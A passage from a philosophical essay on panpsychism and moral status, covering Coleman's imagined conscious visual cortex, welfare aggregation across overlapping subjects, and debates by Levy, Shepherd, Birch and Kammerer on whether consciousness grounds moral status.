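Vincent has read everything Coleman has read, including a good deal of panpsychism. He processes images day and night, has no say in when he starts or stops, and thinks the job would pay about £35,000 a year elsewhere. He sees Coleman's friends but will never have any himself. He isn't in pain, but he suspects that Coleman's pain circuits are much worse off, and he also worries about the liver. He complains that he has a sophisticated mind but no freedom, no body to control and no projects of his own, and that he exists only to serve someone else. Coleman calls this "objective" suffering, because even a contented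 slave may be badly off.

There is no obvious remedy. Nobody could give Vincent his own body without killing Coleman, and if Coleman killed himself, Vincent would die too. Coleman thinks the problem remains even without a remedy. He says that if every breath we took killed millions of tiny conscious beings in the air, we wouldn't just carry on as if it didn't matter.

Coleman admits that he may have made the letter up, and he doesn't insist that a visual cortex could think all this. He claims that if panpsychism is true, many brain areas, circuits and larger networks are probably conscious, and so are other organs. The human visual cortex has four to six billion neurons, far more than a cat's whole brain, so a panpsychist who thinks a cat is a subject can't easily dismiss Vincent as too simple to be one.

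Coleman argues mainly against panpsychists who believe in God. If a benevolent God could have made human minds without creating any Vincents, it's hard to see why he didn't. People often explain suffering as necessary for freedom or moral growth, but Vincent gets neither. An afterlife as a detached visual cortex doesn't seem like much compensation either.

The letter is moving largely because Vincent thinks like a person, and it's unclear how he could. If he is only the visual cortex, he probably can't long for friends or resent his work. If he includes enough of the brain to have Coleman's thoughts, he presumably has Coleman's desires too. He would then think of himself as Sam, a philosopher with a body and friends, and wouldn't feel left out. To be frustrated, Vincent would need a person's thoughts and desires that the person lacks, and panpsychism doesn't explain where he would get them.

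Coleman can reply that Vincent's suffering is objective and doesn't depend on what he wants. But it isn't obvious that freedom and a body would be good for a visual cortex. Coleman himself appeals to Aristotle's idea that an organ's function is defined by the organism it serves. By that standard, an eye flourishes when it sees well, and Vincent is flourishing too. The pain circuits are a stronger case, because if they are conscious and only ever feel pain, their lives are awful regardless of what sort of life suits a circuit.

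### Could panpsychists get rid of Vincent?

Goff suggested to Coleman that consciousness might exist in particles and in whole organisms but in nothing between them. Coleman finds this too convenient. On most views that allow new subjects to emerge, they do so when matter becomes complex enough, but any threshold of complexity that excluded Vincent would also exclude cats and dogs.

Biopsychist panpsychists, who hold that organisms are the only larger experiencers, can use Mathews's test of self-maintenance instead of complexity. This gives them a principled reason to exclude Vincent, because a cat maintains itself, whereas the rest of the body builds a visual cortex and keeps it alive. They still have to explain why self-maintenance would determine whether something feels. Individual cells also maintain themselves, so a human body might still contain trillions of simple experiencers.

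The fusion view excludes every experiencer inside the large one, but Coleman thinks it gives up what made panpsychism attractive. If small subjects cause a large subject and then vanish, they don't explain how it came to be conscious, and unconscious matter might have caused it just as well. A panpsychist who adopts fusion to avoid a moral problem about Vincent may also face a new one about electrons. A human brain contains about 4 × 10²⁶ electrons, and if each was an experiencer until it fused with the others, the growth of one brain ended that many experiencers.

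Coleman calls integrated information theory's rule against overlapping subjects "strikingly ad hoc", because the rest of the theory ties experience to an amount of integrated information, and brain areas have plenty of it. Another problem, which Roelofs and Buchanan mention, is that the theory implies that some easily built grids of logic gates are in some sense more conscious than people. The theory also conflicts with Cutter's principle about duplicates, because it implies that a visual cortex kept running in a vat might be conscious while an exact duplicate inside a working brain would not be.

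Mørch argues more directly that two subjects can't share a single experience. Coleman answers that Vincent's matter can be part of Coleman's body without Vincent's experiences being part of Coleman's mind. Vincent might have his own visual experiences while Coleman has copies of them.

This answer keeps Vincent in existence, but it is awkward for a constitutive panpsychist. If Coleman's experience of red is a copy of Vincent's, it is a new experience, and the panpsychist has to explain where it came from. This problem doesn't arise if Vincent's experience is literally part of Coleman's, so constitutive panpsychists have a strong reason to say that overlapping subjects share experiences, as Goff and Roelofs do.

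### Subjects that didn't choose

In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, Crummett (2022) defines a "non-agential subject" as one that exists within an organism and has conscious experiences in a morally significant way, but isn't morally responsible for some or all of what the organism voluntarily does. Crummett argues that it is a live possibility that typical adults contain such subjects. Panpsychism is one of several views that could imply this. Another is the view that even an ordinary brain contains two subjects, which some philosophers conclude from research on patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected.

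It would be morally alarming if people contained other experiencers whose lives were bad. The philosopher Evan Williams describes a worst case in which 300 million Americans each contain a bored, frustrated and enslaved right hemisphere. Crummett adds that such subjects' lives might be "worse than death", in which case our staying alive is bad for them.

Crummett thinks non-agential subjects would have surprising implications for many ethical issues. Punishment seems an obvious example. If a court sends a thief to prison, it also imprisons every subject inside him, including those that had no part in the theft. People's freedom to take risks with their own bodies would also be harder to defend. A marathon runner accepts hours of pain to finish the race, but a part of her brain that feels the pain and knows nothing about the race never agreed to it.

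Crummett's definition requires experience that is already morally significant, so a panpsychist who thinks the electrons in her head don't matter can accept it without counting them. The difficult cases are larger parts of the brain, whose experiences are more like a person's.

### One headache or several?

Suppose Nadia has a headache that reduces her welfare by 5 units, and that three overlapping parts of her brain are also conscious and each feel the headache as badly as she does. We usually assume that minds are separate when we add up welfare, but as Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* notes, that assumption fails if small minds form larger ones. We could then count either the subjects in pain or the pains themselves.

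| View | Subjects in pain | Pains | Loss, counting subjects | Loss, counting pains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts share Nadia's pain | 4 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| The parts have copies of her pain | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Fusion, or integrated information theory | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If everybody contains three such parts, every headache is four times as bad as we thought. Someone with one tablet to give away should still give it to whoever has the worst headache, but Cutter points out that the larger numbers can change what we ought to do in other cases. Suppose you could bring Nadia a tablet only by breaking a promise to someone else. Many people think that you should keep a promise unless breaking it would do enough good. Preventing a loss of 20 units might be enough, even if preventing a loss of 5 would not be.

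People may also contain different numbers of subjects. If one person's brain has 86 billion neurons and another's has 80 billion, and removing any 100 neurons from either would leave a conscious part, the larger brain contains roughly (86 ÷ 80)¹⁰⁰, or about 1,400, times as many such parts. If relieving more subjects is better, other things being equal, we reach the very implausible conclusion that a single headache tablet should go to the person with the larger brain, even if both people's headaches feel exactly the same.

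Counting pains avoids this result if all the parts share one headache. Cutter objects that it treats people as mere receptacles for experiences. He thinks that if one person is in intense pain, making a second person feel that very same pain would make things worse. Coleman agrees, and compares the case to two conjoined people who share one tumour. A doctor would have two patients to counsel, and he thinks two subjects who share a pain must likewise have two experiencings of it.

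These objections are persuasive when the second subject is someone with a life of her own. If surgeons connected Nadia's brain to her friend's so that both felt the same headache, it would ruin the friend's afternoon as well as Nadia's. But Nadia's brain minus one neuron has no life separate from hers. She feels everything it feels, and presumably wants whatever it may want. So perhaps a shared pain counts again only to the extent that it does further damage in another subject's mental life. This would explain why the friend matters separately, and why it seems absurd to favour people with larger brains.

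A conscious pain circuit would be a harder case. During her headache, Nadia also has a cup of tea, the radio and the prospect of feeling better by evening. If the circuit experiences nothing but the pain it shares with her, counting that pain once, at the value it has for Nadia, may leave out most of what makes it bad for the circuit. The reply works well for nearly complete copies of a person but less well for small parts, and a constitutive panpsychist is likely to believe that both kinds of experiencer exist.

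Cutter also doubts that there is only one pain to count. On one account, an experience is a subject's having a certain feeling at a certain time, so different subjects have different experiences. On another, a pain is a physical event in the brain, and there are many slightly smaller events, each leaving out the movement of one particle, that seem to qualify equally well as pains. A panpsychist can reject the first account and say that two subjects can have the same experience. Universalists will find the second harder to reject, because they have already refused to distinguish between a brain and nearly all of it.

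### Unity, selfhood and agency

Perhaps only unified subjects count. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) examines how to tell whether an animal contains more than one subject. It describes a man in a jazz club who smells cigar smoke and hears a trumpet. There is something it is like for him to have both experiences together, which the paper calls being phenomenally unified. On its account, experiences belong to the same subject if and only if they are unified in this way.

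Nadia's headache is unified with her experience of the radio, so on this principle any subject that has that very headache also hears the radio. This rules out a pain circuit that shares her headache but hears nothing, though not a circuit with its own copy of the headache or a nearly complete brain that shares all her experiences. The principle also conflicts with versions of constitutive panpsychism on which small subjects share only some of a larger subject's experiences.

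Unity isn't much help as a test of moral status either, since an electron with a single simple experience passes it. A panpsychist could count only the largest unified subject, whatever her view of combination, but then whether someone counts would depend on that person's surroundings. If Nadia became part of a larger unified mind, she would stop counting, even if she had exactly the same headache as before.

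Gottlieb and Fischer count only subjects that are conscious non-derivatively, meaning not merely because they contain something else that is conscious. On constitutive panpsychism, Nadia is conscious because her particles are, so this test would seem to include the particles and exclude her. To get the intended result, which is to count Nadia and not her parts, a panpsychist has to hold that human subjects are fundamental, and give up explaining human consciousness as nothing more than simple experiences suitably arranged.

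Requiring selfhood would exclude more. Roelofs and Kuske cite Shani's view that certain forms of consciousness occur only in systems that construct and maintain an inner domain, and animals with brains are the clearest examples. A visual cortex doesn't seem to do this, and Vincent complains that he can't feel where he ends. Any panpsychist can use this test, because it allows inner experiencers to exist and denies only that they matter. But if a pain circuit is in agony, it's hard to see why that should matter less because the circuit can't tell itself from its surroundings. Anyone persuaded by the case of Piotr can't easily dismiss the circuit for this reason.

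The last test is agency. Vincent seems to lack it, since incoming signals determine what he does and perhaps what he thinks. Coleman replies that Vincent still has "agentiality", meaning that he is suited to agency and would become an agent if freed from these constraints. Coleman supports this with evidence that brain tissue is adaptable. When researchers connected ferrets' visual inputs to their auditory cortex, the cortex reorganised itself and the ferrets could see. Coleman thinks that being suited to agency matters more than being free to exercise it, because you would still have moral status if God blocked your agency.

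The example about God is convincing, but agentiality may be too easy to have. A liver might become an agent if someone rebuilt enough of it. A panpsychist could limit how much rebuilding is allowed, but pain doesn't seem to need agency to matter. If Piotr, who already can't move or speak during his agony, also permanently lost all control over his thoughts, his pain would still be a reason to help him.

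## Whether experience or mental complexity explains differences in moral status

Panpsychists who want to deny moral status to electrons or parts of brains often point out that these things lack agency, selfhood or memory. A critic can then ask whether moral status depends only on these traits and not on consciousness at all. If panpsychism is true, a person and an electron are both conscious, yet nearly everyone thinks the person matters far more. Unlike the electron, she remembers her childhood, makes plans and judges how well her life is going.

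The critic now suggests that consciousness isn't even necessary for moral status. This goes further than the complaint that a property everything has can't explain moral differences, since such a property could still be necessary.

A panpsychist may answer that the person's experience is also much richer. But her memory and understanding seem to produce much of that richness, so the critic can ask why the experience, rather than these abilities, should explain the difference in moral status.

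### Mice, mantis shrimps and dull experiences

Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, argues against the importance of consciousness without relying on panpsychism. He says that his pains are intense but his other experiences seem duller than other people's, and he doesn't think the feel of a John Coltrane solo is what makes it engrossing. He asks, half joking, whether killing him would be less wrong than killing someone with a livelier inner life, or even killing a kitten.

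Kriegel, Charles Siewert and Diane O'Leary think that being conscious gives someone special moral protection against being sacrificed simply because others would gain more than she loses. Levy objects that mice are almost certainly conscious. If consciousness alone brought this protection, it would be wrong to set traps around a grain silo, even if only a few mice would die and many people depended on the grain. Levy opposes factory farming and thinks we give animals far too little weight, but he doesn't believe we owe mice the same respect we owe people.

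Levy doubts that people would receive the most protection if it grew with the richness of experience instead. A mantis shrimp has 12 to 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell, while he counts three in humans. Platypuses can detect electric fields, and bees the Earth's magnetic field. An animal's pain may also be worse than ours because the animal can't tell itself that it will soon be over.

The same problem arises among people. Levy discusses Shepherd's example of a composer and a child who both listen to a Debussy étude. The composer gets more out of the music, but the child's enjoyment of games may be purer and more intense than anything the composer can still feel, so Shepherd thinks overall comparisons will rarely be appropriate. Levy replies that advantages in different areas might go together. Someone who finds music unusually vivid has more reason to study it, and studying it may make it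 more vivid still. Some people could then end up with richer experience overall, and an account that based moral status on richness would have to rank them above everyone else. If the differences in richness even out instead, richness can't explain why people matter more than mice.

The mantis shrimp is less of a problem than it appears, because what an animal experiences presumably depends on what its brain does with the signals, not on how many kinds of cell send them. But that answer helps Levy, since it appeals to mental processing. A unitarian, who weighs equal interests equally, has a better answer about the silo: she can give mice and people the same protection and still save the grain, because a person who starves usually loses more than a mouse does. But to explain what more the person loses, she will probably mention the person's plans, friendships and the years they were looking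 forward to, and these depend heavily on the mental sophistication that Levy thinks we should credit.

### Feeling and information

Levy proposes that most of a being's moral status comes from functional properties, which consist in what its states do. His main example is access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information that is available throughout a mind for thinking, speaking and acting. For example, when you notice that it's raining, you can mention it, worry about the washing and reach for an umbrella. A machine might use information in the same way without feeling anything.

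According to Levy, philosophers who defend phenomenal consciousness beg the question, because they credit it with advantages that access consciousness also has. Kriegel and O'Leary appeal to its privacy, since only you can have your experiences. But Levy's silent thought about giraffes is also private unless he tells someone, whether or not it feels like anything. Siewert and O'Leary add that each person's stream of experience is hers alone, which makes her irreplaceable, but her access-conscious thoughts are also hers alone.

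Gwen Bradford imagines a prisoner who wants his children to flourish but can't find out whether they do. She thinks he would be much better off if he were aware that they were flourishing. Levy replies that the prisoner lacks information, so the example compares knowing with not knowing and shows nothing about feeling.

Siewert also holds that people make their words their own by experiencing themselves as endorsing them. Levy's counterexample is Donald, whose phenomenal consciousness comes and goes while his thinking continues normally. Donald says something racist and endorses it. Nobody would excuse him on the ground that he might have felt nothing at that moment.

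These objections succeed against the arguments Levy discusses, but they don't show that access consciousness matters on its own. If the prisoner felt nothing before or after hearing about his children, it's much less clear that the news would do him any good. Levy also makes an exception for pain, which he thinks is bad largely because of how it seems. This is a large exception because experience-based accounts have always relied heavily on pain.

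One of Kriegel's thought experiments, adapted from Siewert, separates feeling from information. God offers you astonishing success for the rest of your life, but in return will take away all your experience and leave the rest of your mind as it was. Kriegel thinks that such a life would be worth nothing to him, and that he would be just as happy for God to destroy him and replace him with a duplicate. Levy suspects that this reaction is peculiar to our time, because the Greeks of Homer's age might have gladly accepted the offer for the sake of glory. He admits, though, that they may simply have thought glory was worth dying for, in which case they could agree with Kriegel that losing all experience is as bad as dying.

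Kammerer goes further than Levy. He argues that conscious states probably play no distinctive role in grounding value compared with the most similar states that involve no experience. But his argument presupposes that minds are nothing over and above ordinary material processes, which most panpsychists will reject.

### Value without experience

If functional properties can give moral status to something that feels nothing, then experience isn't necessary for moral status. Shepherd argues in *Non-human moral status* that we should take this possibility seriously, although he has defended a consciousness-based view himself.

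Shepherd thinks that much of our confidence that consciousness is necessary for value comes from ignorance. To judge whether a non-conscious mind could contain anything valuable, people usually look for what is valuable in their own minds and imagine it without consciousness. But people can introspect only what is conscious, so they wouldn't find unconscious value this way even if it existed. Someone might reply that our unconscious pains and frustrated desires don't seem to bother us. Shepherd cites Carruthers, who thinks that a conscious person identifies only with her conscious desires, so she could easily be wrong if she denies that frustrating her unconscious ones harms her.

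Shepherd also imagines two creatures that feel nothing. One is about as simple as a snail, while the other raises its young, forms relationships, learns about the world and carries out long-term plans. Someone wants to clear a field for a mediocre music festival, which would mean exterminating whichever creature lives there. If moral status requires consciousness, exterminating either creature wrongs it no more than moving rocks wrongs the rocks. Shepherd leans towards protecting at least the sophisticated one, because its life contains things that many philosophers count as good for whoever has them.

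The example is effective partly because it's hard to think of a parent caring for its young without thinking of it as conscious. Shepherd's doubts about imagination apply here too. If we can't picture a mind without experience well enough to judge that it contains nothing of value, we probably can't judge that it contains something of value either. Shepherd is still drawn to the view that consciousness is necessary for moral status, but he thinks it is too uncertain to settle policy by itself, so policies meant to protect non-humans should allow for other grounds of moral status.

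### Consciousness without psychology

Panpsychism may have a special difficulty in explaining why consciousness matters. In the symposium paper *Panpsychism and the Depsychologization of Consciousness*, Nagasawa and Frankish (2021) both raise problems for the panpsychist's explanation of human consciousness. Frankish objects that panpsychism gives a good answer to a bad question, which is how to find a place in nature for "depsychologized" consciousness. By this he means consciousness that philosophers define by how it feels and not by what it does in a mind. If consciousness doesn't have to do anything psychological, it is much easier to suppose that electrons have it. But Frankish thinks the panpsychist then can't explain why it should matter to living creatures like us.

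The contrast is clearest in the case of pain, which Frankish (2024) describes in two ways in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*. In functional terms, pain is a hugely complex reaction to something harmful, involving changes in the body, behaviour and the whole mind. The depsychologized conception treats pain as simple awfulness, distinct from all these reactions. As an illusionist, Frankish denies that anything fits the second description, but he doesn't deny that people suffer. He compares this to biologists giving up the idea of a vital force without denying that people were alive. In his view, consciousness still grounds ethical value, but as a set of functional processes.

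Russellian panpsychists have a partial answer. On their view, when Jane breaks her leg, her experience drives the reactions in her brain. That gives experience effects, but it doesn't make those effects depend on the awfulness of Jane's pain. If something with a different intrinsic nature played the same role in her brain, she would still cry out and clutch her leg. The panpsychist has to insist that it matters a great deal whether the thing playing that role is agony.

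Piotr's forgotten hour of agony seems to show that pain can be terrible without outward signs or lasting effects. But his brain is reacting throughout, so the case doesn't settle whether pain would be terrible if it had no effects at all.

### The robot and the slime

If value lies in what a mind does, it might lie in how a subject evaluates its experience. Morozov takes this idea from Kammerer, who proposed it to help illusionists. On this proposal, an experience is bad because its subject takes a negative attitude towards it. The attitude is purely functional, so the proposal doesn't need any special feeling. Panpsychists could adopt it and still believe in feelings, as long as they deny that how an experience feels is what makes it good or bad. Electrons could then be conscious without having moral status, because they presumably can't evaluate anything.

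A person differs from an electron both in what she feels and in what her mind can do, so comparing the two won't tell us whether this proposal is right. Morozov separates these differences with two cases. He imagines a robot, based on one of Block's thought experiments, that functions just as a human being does but has no experience. He also returns to his slime with no cognitive abilities, but this time supposes that it feels pain. The robot can evaluate its states and the slime can't, so the proposal implies that only the robot matters. Morozov thinks that only the slime does, because it would be wrong to torture it for fun, whereas there is no reason to care about the welfare of a robot that feels nothing.

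Many people do think we should treat such a robot decently, and Morozov offers two explanations. First, nobody knows how a brain produces consciousness, so it's natural to suspect that anything that works like a human is conscious too. Second, torturing something that responds as a suffering person would is a sign of bad character, even if nothing is suffering. These explanations are plausible, but they won't convince Levy, who suspects that dissecting Kriegel's imaginary robot child would wrong it almost as much as dissecting a biological child would wrong the child.

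The slime is the better case. Even Levy allows that experience may be enough for some moral value. The judgement about the slime also fits what we think about real beings. A newborn baby's pain is no less bad because the baby can't form a considered opinion of it. Someone might still object that a being that can't reflect on its life has no welfare. Morozov replies that a painless life would be better for the slime than a painful one, and that torturing it would be wrong even if it had no welfare.

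A defender of the evaluation proposal can argue that if the slime minds its pain, however crudely, it is evaluating it. If it doesn't mind the pain, the pain may not be bad for it. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them, and it isn't obvious that their pain is bad in the way ordinary pain is.

This reply still gives evaluation a role, but it makes evaluation very easy. If finding something unpleasant is a way of evaluating it, then evaluation needs no planning, memory or understanding. The panpsychist could no longer exclude electrons just because their minds are simple, since an electron that felt displeasure would also be evaluating its experience.

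Morozov concludes that the problem for panpsychism remains, because very simple experiencers would still have at least minimal moral status. But the slime matters because it can be in pain, so the case doesn't support the idea that an electron matters even if its experience is never pleasant or unpleasant.

### Mass, weight and a factor of one

On an experience-based account, mental complexity can explain many differences in moral status even though experience is required for having any. Lee compares experience to gravity and mental complexity to mass. Things have weight only under the pull of gravity, and their mass determines how much they weigh, but a thing far from any gravity still has mass. On Earth, a 70-kilogram man weighs ten times as much as a 7-kilogram baby. Mass explains the whole difference in weight because gravity pulls equally on every kilogram of both, though neither would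 weigh anything without gravity.

Lee uses the analogy to show that even if only conscious things have welfare, some of the goods that determine it could be ones that don't involve experience. Someone might think, for instance, that satisfied desires are the only basic good and that even thermostats have desires, but that only conscious beings benefit when their desires are satisfied. Lee considers this view consistent but doesn't accept it.

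A panpsychist can adapt the idea to moral status. Let *C* be 1 if a being is conscious and 0 if it isn't, and let *M* measure its mental complexity. Suppose that its degree of moral status is *C* × *M*. With invented figures:

Person: 1 × 100 = 100

Squirrel: 1 × 10 = 10

Person without experience: 0 × 100 = 0

The person counts for ten times as much as the squirrel, and *C* doesn't explain that difference because it is 1 for both. But if the person's *C* were 0, the person wouldn't count at all. If everything in the universe were conscious, *C* would explain no actual difference in moral status, but moral status would still require consciousness.

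Multiplying the values also helps with a puzzle that Levy raises. Kriegel thinks that writing a great book would add nothing to your life if you experienced nothing. Many philosophers also think that having only the experience of writing one, produced by a machine, would be worth much less than actually writing it. Levy asks how an achievement that is worth nothing without experience could add anything to experience. If the values multiply, the achievement can add nothing when experience counts as 0 and a great deal when it counts as 1. But this doesn't explain *why* they multiply. Bradford suggests that consciousness unites an achievement with the person whose achievement it is, and Levy objects that access consciousness could do that just as well. Lee could appeal again to the idea that welfare requires a point of view, but Levy would reply that a point of view is functional too.

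The simple product also gives the wrong result for the slime. The slime's complexity is 0, so its moral status is 0 under this rule, even when it's in agony. The obvious repair is to add a term, *F*, for the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. The table compares both versions with a rule closer to Levy's view, on which complexity counts with or without consciousness. It assumes that electrons are conscious but feel neither pleasure nor pain.

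| Being | *C* | *M* | *F* | *C* × *M* | *C* × (*M* + *F*) | *M* + *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Squirrel | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Slime | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Electron | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The repaired product and the rule closer to Levy's view give different results only for the robot. If people, squirrels and electrons are all conscious, nothing we could learn about them would help us choose between the two.

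### Does this save experience-based accounts?

As the quark example showed, a property can be required for having interests without being morally important. Lee gives consisting of atoms as another example. If we added a factor for having atoms to the product, it too would equal 1 for every person and animal. To see why consciousness is different, we have to imagine each factor being 0. An angel with no atoms that could suffer and make plans would surely still matter. But many people think that nothing would be good or bad for a person who had lost all experience. So the defence of consciousness depends on the same kind of imaginary case that Levy and Shepherd distrust.

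If universalism is true, every object is conscious. The robot is too, so its *C* is 1 and the last disagreement in the table disappears. The experience-based account and its functional rival would then agree about everything that actually exists. Anyone deciding whom to help could ignore consciousness and consider only what each being can feel and what its mind can do. On more restrictive kinds of panpsychism, the robot might contain conscious particles without being conscious itself, so the two accounts could still disagree about what we owe it.

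The repaired product is also incompatible with broad sentientism. Electrons get 0 in the table although they are conscious, so consciousness isn't enough for moral status. A broad sentientist could add 1 for bare experience, but she would then have to say how much that 1 counts compared with a person's 110, which matters because there are so many electrons.

But this is still an experience-based account. In a survey of the field, Shepherd calls a view consciousness-based if it holds that moral status requires consciousness, even if it also holds that other things help determine how much a being matters. On one such view, a bonobo matters more than a snail partly because it is more sophisticated and can acquire knowledge and form relationships. The defender does give up the stronger claim, which Morozov attributes to "strong" sentientists, that consciousness alone determines moral status.

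The critics' case is also weaker for pain than for planning and memory. They start from the premise that a person's moral status must come from whatever separates her from an electron. But one thing that separates them is that she can be in agony, which is a difference in experience even if both are conscious. The slime has no more memory, planning or understanding than the creature that experiences only an unvarying hum. But the slime feels pain and the other creature can't, so it would still be wrong to torture the slime.

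## If consciousness is one of many similar properties

The slime seems to matter because it is in pain, however simple its mind is. This assumes that feeling pain is one definite property, which a creature either has or lacks. Panpsychists can assume this because they think experience is a basic feature of the world. Materialists think experience is a complicated physical process, and complicated processes tend to have close variants. If some of these variants are just as good a basis for moral status, or if nothing determines which of them the word "consciousness" refers to, then experience-based accounts face a problem even if panpsychism is false.

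### An alien without neurons

The line between conscious beings and everything else seems extraordinarily deep, and the philosopher Galen Strawson has suggested that it may be the most important theoretical line in all of reality. Geoffrey Lee (2012), in *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness*, argues that materialists aren't entitled to think the line is that deep. On his alternative, deflationary pluralism, our consciousness is one of a family of similar properties that are all about equally significant.

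Suppose that human consciousness turns out to be neurons across the brain firing in step, about 40 times a second, which brings together information from different parts of the mind. Now imagine aliens without neurons who also bring information together and use it to decide what to do, but by a completely different mechanism. If consciousness is the synchronised firing, there is nothing it is like to be one of these aliens, which on the common-sense view makes them profoundly different from us. Geoffrey Lee suggests that they may have a different property that does a similar job and is just as significant. He calls such beings "quasi-conscious".

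His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If materialism is true, consciousness is a complex physical property.
2. Introspection doesn't reveal the nature of this property.
3. How significant a complex property is depends on its nature, and perhaps on its physical surroundings.
4. So someone who knows its nature from the outside can judge its significance better than someone who merely has it.
5. From the outside, the aliens' property looks as significant as ours.
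6. So materialists have reason to believe that it is.

To support the fifth step, he imagines a scientist who knows everything about how humans and aliens work but has no conscious experience. He doubts that this scientist would find anything that made the humans stand out.

One could object that we know how much consciousness matters by having it, so whatever physical property it turns out to be must matter that much. John Hawthorne defends this way of reasoning with the example of truth. If truth is a complex relation between sentences and the world, slightly different relations would look just as important to an outsider. But if someone tells me my hair is on fire, I want to know whether that is true, not whether it stands in one of these other relations to the world. Geoffrey Lee answers that if a property's significance depends on its nature, it's hard to see how people who don't know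 its nature could be better judges of its significance. His reply challenges Hawthorne's reasoning, but it doesn't explain away our preference for truth in the example.

Geoffrey Lee defends his conclusion mainly as a claim about how deeply consciousness divides nature. To draw an ethical conclusion from it, we need another premise, which he thinks is part of ordinary thinking. People believe that because a zombie's imitation of pain is nothing like real pain, it isn't bad in the way real pain is. They take the natural difference to explain the moral one. If there is no deep natural difference between a human's pain and the corresponding state of an alien, that explanation fails, and we lose our reason to think the alien's injuries matter less.

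This last step is weaker than it looks, because Geoffrey Lee measures a property's depth by how much it explains, for example about behaviour. He admits that this measure isn't what he originally had in mind, since consciousness might seem just as important even if it had no effects. So the aliens' state could explain as much about them as pain explains about us without being as bad as pain.

A more modest version of the view is harder to reject. Suppose lobsters barely count as conscious, and another community uses a slightly narrower word that excludes them. Both communities say it's wrong to boil conscious animals alive, but only ours concludes that it's wrong to boil lobsters. If the two words pick out nearly identical physical properties, it's hard for a materialist to say that their word misses the property that matters. Derek Parfit thought some questions about personal identity were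 empty in this way, but he found it incredible that the question of whether a wriggling insect is in great pain could be empty too. Geoffrey Lee thinks a materialist has to take that possibility seriously.

### Two candidates for one word

In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Jonathan Birch (2022) argues that this problem could affect most of the animal kingdom. He considers type-B materialism, a popular view on which experience is physical but can't be deduced from the physical facts. Its defenders usually explain this by the special way we think about experience. We attend to our own experiences and mean "*that* sort of thing". On this view, many of our other beliefs about consciousness are wrong, such as the belief that nothing physical could explain it. Those beliefs therefore can't determine what the word "consciousness" refers to, so it has to refer to whatever physical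 property is present in the states we pick out.

When a person is conscious, at least two properties are present. One, *F*, is functional and might consist in information becoming available throughout the mind. The other, *N*, is the neural mechanism that produces *F* in people, and it probably depends on the neocortex, a part of the brain found only in mammals. Since *F* and *N* always occur together in human beings, the way we use the word "conscious" gives us no reason to think it refers to one rather than the other.

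Carruthers gives the analogy of a woman who calls certain places "that sort of neighbourhood". If every such neighbourhood in her country is both prosperous and nearly free of guns, we may not know which feature she means. We could take her to a country where the two don't always occur together and see which places she describes that way. But nobody can try out a bird's mental states and report whether they are of the right sort.

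Birch discusses a possible solution from Nicholas Shea, who proposes that a word refers to whatever explains the successful predictions we make with it. For instance, we can predict that people are likely to remember what they consciously saw. Birch replies that *F* and *N* explain this equally well, *F* in terms of how the mind works and *N* in terms of how the brain works. To decide between them, we would need successful predictions about animals that have only *F*, but we can't call those predictions successful without first assuming that such animals are conscious.

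Birds, fish, octopuses and insects may well have *F* without *N*. If so, there is no fact about whether they are conscious, and knowing everything about their brains would not settle the question. This matters because Birch thinks that interests which register in conscious experience deserve higher priority than those of a similar being without experience. He describes a study in which Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. The animals groomed the injured spot until they received a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid the chamber where they had been injured and to prefer one where they had received the anaesthetic. The injury was evidently bad by the octopuses' own standards, but if they have *F* without *N*, there may be no fact about whether it hurt.

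All sorts of words have borderline cases, and a few borderline species wouldn't cause much trouble. Here the unclear cases are most animals. Birch considers four rules for dealing with them:

| Rule for animals that are neither clearly conscious nor clearly not | Birch's worry |
|---|---|
| Treat them either way, as long as you are consistent | A huge amount depends on one arbitrary choice |
| Treat them exactly like conscious animals | It ignores whether an animal is clearly conscious |
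| Treat them as conscious, but always put clearly conscious animals first | It favours animals for having brains like ours |
| Treat them as conscious, but give clearly conscious animals extra weight | The same, and nobody knows how much extra |

To show what is wrong with favouring brains like ours, Birch imagines a bird that has evolved to reflect on its own experience and on ethics. Its word for consciousness would be indeterminate between *F* and the mechanism behind *F* in bird brains. If we may favour mammals for having brains like ours, the bird may give our pain less weight because we lack its sort of brain.

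The example seems to make the second rule more attractive than Birch allows. He objects that if we had to choose between saving a clearly conscious animal from torture and saving one whose consciousness is indeterminate, we should save the clearly conscious one. But here a "clearly conscious" animal is just one that has *N* as well as *F*, and the reflective bird could reasonably ask why *N* should give an animal priority. If it shouldn't, we can treat both animals alike. The drawback is that *F* now determines who matters, and we have chosen it for moral reasons, because we share it with the bird, rather than because we discovered that it is consciousness. Carruthers would add that *F* itself comes in more and less specific versions, so we would face a similar choice again.

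### Why think that pain is bad?

Kammerer's *Ethics without sentience* (2022) extends this into a general attack. He complains that philosophers use sentience as a "magic bullet" to sort creatures into those with a special moral status and those without, although they don't agree on what sentience is. His two arguments assume that materialism is true, and that introspection misleads us because experience doesn't seem physical.

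The argument from indeterminacy draws on Birch, Papineau and Carruthers. Whatever process constitutes human consciousness, other species will have processes that resemble it in some ways and not in others. Whether these processes are similar enough to count as consciousness will often depend on how we decide to use the word. Kammerer thinks that moral status can't depend on such a decision, so sentience can't confer it.

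The argument from justification doesn't depend on any of this. Kammerer observes that people can be badly wrong about what is valuable, as most Greeks were about slavery, but that pain looks like an exception, because it seems you only have to attend to it to know that it's bad. If introspection is wrong about what pain is, though, it's not clear why we should trust it about how bad pain is. Suppose scientists found a single physical property behind every human experience and could say exactly which animals had it. We could still ask why that property should matter, since our certainty that it did came from introspection, and the property turned out to be nothing like what we introspected.

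Kammerer draws an analogy with people who think that we must do whatever God wants because God is perfectly good. If they learned that "God" was really the whole of nature, or aliens running a simulation, they would lose their reason to obey, but it wouldn't follow that they shouldn't. Similarly, the argument from justification shows only that we have less reason than we thought to be confident that pain is bad, not that pain isn't bad. That would weaken the case of Piotr, whose forgotten agony seemed terrible because of how it felt.

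### "Everything is conscious" and "nothing is conscious"

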